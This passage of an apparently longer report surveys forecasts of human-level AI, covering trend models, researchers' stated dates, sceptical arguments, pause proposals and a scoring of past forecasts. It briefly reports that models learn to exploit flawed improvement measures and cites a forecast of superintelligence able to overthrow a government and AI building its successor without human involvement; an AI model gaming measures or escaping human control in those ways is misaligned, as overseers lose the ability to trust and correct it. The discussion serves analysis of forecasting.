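log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

This gives about 70% success for a five-minute task, 57% for an eight-hour task and 53% for a 40-hour task. On METR's tasks, a model's success rate can fall from nearly 100% on short tasks to nearly zero on long enough ones. Mertens and colleagues call that pattern "crashing waves", because AI would take over one length of task after another quite suddenly. They call their own result a "rising tide", in which AI gradually gets better at almost everything.

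The MIT study found a shorter doubling time than METR did, 2.7 months, even though the share of acceptable work rose slowly and steadily. Both can be true because the curve is so flat. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model that improves by two points can handle tasks twice as long equally well. Two points every 2.7 months is about nine points a year, in line with the 8 to 10 points the study found.

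Mertens and colleagues calculate that by 2030 models will do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably, and 78% to 91% better than an average employee. The tasks exclude purely physical work and include only those where GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Raters also saw each response on its own. A rater who accepts a report without edits may miss a mistake that a client would find a month later, which could partly explain why the curve is so flat.

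The study presents its projection as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly in future. But its data end in the third quarter of 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR reported. If that acceleration extends to ordinary office tasks, the projection could be too low.

### The assumptions that move each date

In Cotra's model, the rate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much as the biological estimates. In the worked example above, algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, close to Cotra's own assumption. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of language model algorithms had been doubling about every eight months. Using that rate in the example moves the crossing for 10³⁴ operations from 2043 to 2035, the same shift as making the requirement a thousand times smaller.

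The AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. There is a case for thinking so. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, so long horizons could get easier to extend. But developers might also run short of long tasks to train on. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before it, n doublings take

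4 × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g) months

When LEAP's panelists answered in April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It would have to double 10.4 times to reach the working year that Kokotajlo requires.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | July 2028 |
| The same | October 2029 |
| 10% longer | December 2031 |

Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 fits the first row, although the AI Futures Project's full model is far more complicated than the table. Changing only the setting for how doubling times change can move that model's Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR's simpler model omits this setting and has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the full model. A few years of data can't show reliably whether doublings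 are getting shorter, since a change in METR's task set can produce the same pattern.

The MIT projection depends on the failure rate continuing to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. From 30% in late 2025, the rate would fall to 1% around the end of 2037 if it halved every two and a half years, or in about 2050 if it halved every five.

All of these changes move the date by years or a couple of decades, but none moves it past 2100, because an exponential trend reaches any fixed level well before then. A trend model can therefore leave serious doubt about this century only if its builder allows for the trend stopping or the level being wrong, as Cotra did by assigning a 10% probability to every anchor being wrong.

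## Who expects it within years, within decades, or not this century

If the trend continues, AI will reach human level long before 2100, so anyone who expects a late date, or none, must think that the trend will break or that it measures the wrong thing. Well-known researchers and company leaders disagree about whether either is true. Most of their dates fall between 2027 and about 2040, and few have published a probability for 2100.

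### Within a few years

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Of the forecasts, his comes closest to describing AI that surpasses people across most domains. FutureSearch lists Amodei among the forecasters who moved their dates later during 2025.

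Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in early 2025 that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an exchange from the end of that year in which Altman called AGI "underdefined" and wished everyone could agree that it had already arrived. Without a fixed definition, a forecast of AGI means little, because the forecaster can later decide that it has come true.

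Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected Altman's suggestion and said AGI should not become a marketing term. His own predicted dates for AGI have changed quickly. The table combines Marcus's quotations with statements in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Date of statement | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
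| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

Over nine months, the late end of the range moved seven years earlier. Hassabis's growing confidence comes partly from progress on AI agents, though in April he still listed unsolved problems: models don't keep learning from new experience, they lose track of important information, and they make basic reasoning mistakes.

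Hassabis also sets a high bar for AGI. In January he defined it as a system with every human cognitive ability, including those needed to produce a theory like general relativity or start a new style of art. He then added the physical skill of elite athletes, and said robotics was still "way off". If the October forecast includes physical skill, robots would have to match elite athletes in about three years, which is much harder to believe than the rest of the forecast.

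Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, has maintained a public forecast for longer than almost anyone. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 because he expected computing power and the world's supply of data to grow exponentially for decades. ITHome's 2023 Chinese news report *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* describes the forecast. In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November he gave a provisional 65% for a date before 2028, the news site Digg reported.

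Keeping the figure at 50% for 15 years as the deadline approached was a large change of view. If the yearly chance is constant, 50% works out to about 4% a year over the 17 years from the end of 2011 to the end of 2028, but about 26% a year with a little over two years left.

Legg's date is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test. The system would first have to pass a broad set of such tasks. Teams with full access to it would then have to search for weak points for months without finding any. Full AGI, which could do things like compose symphonies and invent scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Surpassing most people at most cognitive work falls somewhere between the two, so Legg's date for it is probably around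 2030.

The shortest timelines come from people who think AI will soon take over AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was an over 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks AI will more likely than not beat every human expert before 2029.

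### A decade or more away

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is later partly because full automation is a harder target than AGI. Kokotajlo considers it likely that, within three years, AI-driven research will produce perhaps a decade of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance. He still thinks that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

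Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI would take another decade, according to Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He also called the code that AI agents wrote "slop". By December, agents were doing about 80% of his coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month.

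In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to use its Claude models to speed up research on training. By October he was saying that advanced AI could finish in weeks some tasks that had taken experienced professionals years, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. His ten-year forecast, which people still quote, predates both the job and these remarks, so it is a poor guide to his present view.

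Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says human-level AI is years away and that large language models will not lead to it. He left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data. In June 2026 he said human-level AI would not arrive the next year, but hoped his approach might get "perhaps all the way to human intelligence" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026).

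Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, says AGI won't arrive this decade. But he also says he entirely agrees with the view Hassabis held in January 2026, that it would arrive between 2031 and 2036. Taken literally, this means one of the best-known sceptics expects AGI within about ten years. Marcus and LeCun disagree with the company leaders about which decade AGI will arrive in and which methods will produce it, but neither man's position implies that AI will still fall short of human capability in 2100.

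### Doubts about the question

LeCun also objects to the term AGI. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he argues that people are highly specialised and seem general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to understand. Computers already beat people easily at chess and route planning. This is a fair criticism of the word "general", but it doesn't affect a forecast that compares machines with people one occupation at a time.

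In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to adopt them are separate processes, and that the later ones are limited by how fast people and institutions change. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, because they think what matters is how much power people give a system. Most of their argument concerns deployment and its effects, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect machines to be able to do nearly every job by 2050, with employers taking until 2090 to use them.

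A few academics argue that human-level AI is infeasible. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that learning to behave like a person from examples of human behavior is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast as situations become more complex that no realistic computer could supply them.

Critics reply that the proof covers arbitrary patterns of behavior, and human behavior may have structure that makes it far easier to learn. A machine also doesn't need to imitate people to outperform them. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing like them. The proof doesn't establish how well a system of a given size will do on actual tasks, so it doesn't rule out high performance on them.

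### Whether present methods are enough

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about current approaches, not dates, although people often cite the result as evidence for late dates. A respondent who expected someone to find a better approach by 2030 should also have answered "unlikely". In the Cybernews poll, some researchers thought AGI needed a breakthrough and still gave it an early date.

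The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed, because companies have since expanded reinforcement learning and built systems of many cooperating agents. Some respondents would count these as scaling and others as new methods.

LeCun argues that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, because all the text on the public internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. He made the same argument in late November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Sina, 2026).

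The arithmetic is plausible, since four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, which gives 1.7 megabytes a second. But much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and people blind from birth develop normal intelligence with almost none of it. Leading models also train on images and on practice at tasks, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them. It better explains why robots lag. LeCun's point that no robot can yet do what a cat does is harder to answer. In June he also softened his view of language models, acknowledging that improving them could be one path to human-level AI, though a slow one.

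Evidence from 2026 has badly weakened one version of the premise, that language models can only recombine what people have written. Mother Jones reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The magazine calls the problem perhaps the most important unsolved one in mathematics. The proof doesn't meet Hassabis's test of inventing a great conjecture, and it doesn't address his other complaints. A model that excels at mathematics may still do poorly as an employee if it can't learn on the job.

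### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens when AI does AI research on a fixed supply of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces still better software. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

In a simplified model, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort that AI can supply. If the next doubling needs *x* times as much effort as the last one, it takes *x*/2 times as long.

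| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 25% shorter | Just under 2 years |
| 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 3 times | 50% longer | 57 years |

François Chollet, a researcher known for his tests of abstract reasoning, argued in 2018 that diminishing returns and other limits make an explosion of this kind implausible. His view would correspond to the bottom row of this model. A shortage of chips for experiments has a similar effect to diminishing returns. If doubling AI effort produces only 1.5 times as much research, the first row becomes the second.

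Measurements from 2026 don't settle which row is right. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. OpenAI used a similar metric on its own models and found only a small increase, according to Mother Jones, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Both results are far below the 20-fold speedup needed to fit a decade of progress into six months. But the Anthropic result makes it hard to argue that AI contributes nothing to its own development.

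Researchers were divided before these results came out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. Those at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

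Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought ideas would be harder for AI. One PhD student explained that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the few that will matter. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the best model has beaten human experts on *TasteVal*, a test of research taste, but choosing among experiments is still easier than thinking of a new field.

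Another objection is that improving AI requires someone to define what counts as improvement, and a model will learn to exploit any flawed measure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He proposes measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

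Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. If AI can do that work, it could improve models in many fields at once. Patel's measures are only proxies, though. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job.

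A failure of self-improvement would delay human-level AI much more than it would reduce the chance of its arriving by 2100. Even in the bottom row of the table, ten doublings starting in 2027 would finish in 2084 without new chips or human help.

### Physical work and unwritten knowledge

Much of what people know about their jobs has never been written down. For example, a nurse notices that a patient looks wrong, and an office manager knows whose approval really counts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can learn this knowledge only by being used in each workplace, and that safety rules and caution will slow that use. One expert on the LEAP panel, quoted in Gizmodo, made a similar point by adapting an old saying: "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it".

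The PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that proving a new drug works can take months or years of experiments, so AI will get feedback far more slowly in laboratory science than in programming.

These are good reasons to expect AI to take over work in office software before work in hospitals, but weaker reasons to expect the gap to last until 2100. AI can learn unwritten knowledge the way new employees do, by watching and being corrected, and every copy of a system can share what one copy learns. The main obstacle is that today's models don't retain such lessons, which is the continual learning problem on Hassabis's list. If someone solves it, much of the argument about unwritten knowledge will no longer hold.

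Robots also need hardware, factories and time. But if desk-based AI reached human level in 2042 and robots took 30 years longer, they would get there in 2072. Anyone who expects machines to still fall short of humans at physical work after 2100 needs a reason why that work will remain hard once machines can do the engineering.

### War, regulation and an agreed pause

Many of these forecasts assume that nobody stops the work. Legg's original forecast made an exception for anything "crazy" like a nuclear war, and Christiano and Kokotajlo assume no deliberate slowdown in theirs. That assumption looks less likely to hold than it did a year ago. Amodei has called for companies to slow the release of frontier models without pausing it, and Legg thinks the idea is worth considering. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets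 from theft.

China has rejected Amodei's proposal, according to a headline in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Such rules would also be hard to enforce. One frontier researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called it "a nightmare" to verify that others were following them. None of these proposals would stop AI for decades, since they aim to buy time for safety work.

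Even if AI work halted for 30 years, AGI would still be more likely than not by 2100, based on the forecasts of LEAP's experts. They gave it about a 60% chance by 2065 and 80% by 2100. If all work stopped for 30 years and then resumed where it left off, the chance by 2100 would fall to what they now give for 2070, or about 63%. The halt would have to last 61 years to lower the chance to 20%, which is what they now give for 2039. Their forecasts probably allow for some delays already, so these figures slightly overstate the effect.

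A catastrophe could set AI back more than a treaty could. War could destroy the plants that make advanced chips, or the economy that pays for them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argues that these plants are a bottleneck even in peacetime. Training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, and that AGI can't help build the plants needed to create it.

This argument about 2043 is serious. On the simplified trend used earlier to explain Cotra's model, developers could afford the low figure in 2034 and the high one in 2047. If affordable computation grew half as fast, the high figure would still become affordable in 2068.

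### Laboratories, universities and money

Company leaders have an obvious reason to give early dates, because they need investors. People who doubted AGI were also less likely to start an AGI company. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading labs must raise another $20 billion every year, and that they do it by showing growth. Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. 80,000 Hours still gives the leaders' views some weight and guesses that progress will lag their forecasts by perhaps only a few years.

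Sceptics have incentives too. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that the rest of the industry is taking the wrong route. In universities the pressure is more about reputation. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics assume anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. Another interviewee said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although it circulates freely in Silicon Valley. Staff at frontier AI companies said their managers encouraged them to discuss it.

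Academics who strongly believe in AGI often leave for the companies, which widens the divide between the two groups. Geography may also play a part. A professor from China and a PhD student familiar with European research both described much more scepticism in those regions than in Silicon Valley.

The interviews explain these attitudes better than they measure them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, partly through a programme that trains people to work on AI safety and also funded the study. This recruitment may help explain why 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

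Even the outside evaluators have ties to the companies. Anthropic offered a job to one author of METR's report on the company during the project, and the author declined, Mother Jones reports. METR takes no money from AI labs, and none of its staff held Anthropic shares at the time, but it depends on Anthropic for access.

The most informative statements are those that run against the speaker's interests. Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents five months before Anthropic hired him. Erdil works at a frontier lab and still forecasts 2040. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". The slowdown Amodei has called for would cost Anthropic sales, although rules that slowed everyone could also protect a company already in the lead.

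### What a probability below 20% requires

One way to reach a low figure is to ignore the details of AI and look only at how long people have failed to build AGI. Open Philanthropy published a method for this. It starts with the chance of success someone would have given the first year of the effort, then lowers the yearly chance as failures accumulate. Suppose the effort began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, so there have been 70 years of failure and 74 remain. In a simple version of the method, a first-year chance of *f* gives

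P(AGI by 2100) = 74 / (1/f + 143)

| Chance in the first year | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |

A result below 20% requires a first-year chance of less than 1 in 227, which would have been a reasonable opinion in 1956. But the calculation counts 2026 as one more year of failure, just like 1975. Anyone who relies on it alone must believe that nothing AI has learned to do since then is evidence that it is getting closer to surpassing human capability.

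The other way is to work through the premises. Let *a* be the chance that present methods, with further development, are enough. Let *b* be the chance that researchers find whatever is missing by 2100 if they aren't, and let *c* be the chance that no catastrophe or ban stops the work for the rest of the century. Then

P(by 2100) = c × (a + (1 − a) × b)

Someone who gives present methods a 10% chance of success and sees a 10% risk of a century-long halt must put *b* below 14% to reach an overall forecast under 20%. If they put the risk of a halt at 30%, *b* can be about 20%. Either way, they must think that 74 more years of research will probably fail, even with AI's help and far more money and people than the field has ever had.

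A sceptic could defend such a low *b* by saying that several separate things are missing. If there are four, and each has a 67% chance of being solved by 2100, the chance of solving all four is 0.67⁴, or about 20%, provided the problems are unrelated. But better memory would probably help with continual learning, and one new training method could solve several problems at once, as reinforcement learning improved AI's performance in both mathematics and programming. A 67% chance for each is also quite low for problems that thousands of people are already working on.

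A stricter target makes it much easier to arrive at a probability below 20%. When AI Impacts asked researchers about machines outperforming people in every occupation, many gave this almost no chance of happening by 2100. Someone who thinks at least one occupation will always need a person could agree with them and still expect machines to surpass people in most domains by mid-century.

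## How the forecasts have fared so far

It is too soon to score forecasts for 2100, but some old forecasts predicted human-level AI by dates that have already passed, and they were too early. Forecasters have also predicted when AI would manage many narrower tasks, or milestones. Most of the recent milestone forecasts gave dates that were too late, though some about robots gave dates that were too early.

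### Human-level AI by a date that has passed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 machines could do very little of that work. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov.

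Simon had some evidence for his forecast, since he and Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems from a famous logic book. He took early success at things people find hard as a sign that computers would soon manage the rest. But recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room turned out to be much harder for a computer than logic. Anyone who treats today's results in mathematics as evidence about all kinds of work risks the same mistake, although today's systems can do far more kinds of task than Simon's could.

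The dates implied by most answers to Michie's 1972 poll have also passed. About two-thirds of respondents said 20 or 50 years, meaning 1992 or 2022. The remaining third said more than 50 years and may still be right.

A list of expired forecasts makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. Suppose 100 people made forecasts in 1965, and half said 1985 and half said 2040. In 2026 the record would contain 50 failures and no successes, even if human-level AI arrives in 2040.

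#### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known study of such predictions in 2012. They used 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that the dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. People still cite this as evidence that knowing about AI doesn't help anyone forecast it.

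The comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016. The dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who used a mathematical model would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by people's actual fields, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, although this doesn't tell us which group was more accurate.

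The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence, because only people who expected AI fairly soon could have been proven wrong by 2012. The collection also includes only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to write an article about it.

The AI Impacts surveys reduce that last problem by asking researchers who hadn't volunteered a date. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, an outcome those respondents considered 90% likely, but one result is almost no evidence about whether their later dates are right.

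### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

Milestone forecasts are a better test because they can turn out too late as well as too early. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. For some of these milestones, the table compares the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of feasibility with what happened. Nobody officially decides whether a milestone has been met, so the last column involves some judgement.

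| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | About 2020 | AI beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | About 2024 | Language models could by 2022 |
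| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2016 | About 2050 | AI could by 2026 at the latest |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

Researchers were roughly right about poker, too optimistic about laundry, and too pessimistic about writing and mathematics. Their forecasts for mathematics were by far the furthest off.

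The 2023 survey repeated every task from 2016, whether or not the organisers thought AI could already do it, and respondents gave later dates for most of them. By then GPT-4 had been available for seven months and could write a decent school essay. Some researchers were probably not up to date on what AI could already do, and others may have had a stricter standard in mind than the question required, either of which would make their forecasts look too late.

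#### The open problem in mathematics

In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, respondents to the December 2024 survey expected this in about 2054, four years later than in the previous forecast. AI solved a Millennium problem less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

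To see how surprising this was, suppose the 2023 respondents thought the chance was the same every year. A median of 27 years then gives

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%

for the first three years. One 7% event would be unremarkable among 39 tasks. But respondents expected only six of the 39 to take more than ten years, and AI has come close on at least one of the others. They thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove publishable theorems routinely, including choosing which theorems to prove. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Whether it can choose its own theorems well is less clear.

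The survey's wording excludes human input once the system has the list of problems, so a proof that people had guided would not count. The forecast will probably still prove wrong, because the list includes many problems besides the Millennium ones and AI needs to solve only one problem on the list by itself.

Researchers also got the order of events wrong. The 2024 respondents expected AI to solve a Millennium problem 12 years after HLMI, and those forecasts are compatible because solving one is more than employers ask of any worker. But AI solved one while robots still couldn't wire a house. Solving it took much less of the full range of human ability than researchers had assumed, so it is weaker evidence that HLMI is close than the 24-year error would suggest.

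### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI's scores on three standard tests and the year it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

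| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they amounted to a single piece of evidence, the results would be only about two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The true ratio is probably much closer to that than to 65, which is roughly what multiplying the four ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

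These forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

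On the 38 resolved questions, both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

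Extrapolating from past progress has also worked well for predicting AI's ability to forecast. In October 2025 the institute projected from the trend in AI systems' accuracy that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Its July 2026 analysis suggested that they already had, and on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

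The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The answer will test the forecasters' AGI dates far more directly than any benchmark.

### The expert panel

LEAP's members had seen about three more years of progress than the tournament's forecasters, but they still underestimated how fast AI would improve.

#### The coding benchmark

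In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

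The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. According to a comment on the post, the best four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. Solving three more or three fewer problems would change a model's score by 20 percentage points. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, equivalent to solving eight of 15 problems. The two figures may come from different models or different sets of problems, but the experts' forecasts were too low by either measure.

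Not everyone on the panel was so cautious. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

#### The Millennium problem

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The forecast was right in one sense, since the panel thought the event more likely than not and it happened, but the timing was a surprise. It happened roughly in the first year. A 60% chance over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first year, if the event is equally likely to happen in each year that it hasn't already.

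LEAP's experts came much closer to the actual outcome than the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, because AI only had to give a human mathematician substantial help, and its experts answered after several more months of progress.

#### The time horizon

By May 2026, AI had almost reached the time horizon that LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Going from the 3.1 hours measured in May to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. AI would get there in October 2026 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2027 at the older rate of seven months. Unless progress slows well below the older rate, all three forecasts will be too late, the public's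 by about a decade.

### The yearly survey for 2025

AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark scores more accurately than either of these groups did, perhaps because they were forecasting only one year ahead. Epoch AI published the final results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
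| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

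Two of the five benchmark forecasts were very close, one was somewhat high, and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score measures something slightly different from what people forecast.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

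Outdated information explains a good part of the two biggest misses. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they didn't know a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, half as far from the outcome. The revenue figure respondents saw was also several months old, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the growth they expected gives about $22 billion, which closes some 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as the companies' revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

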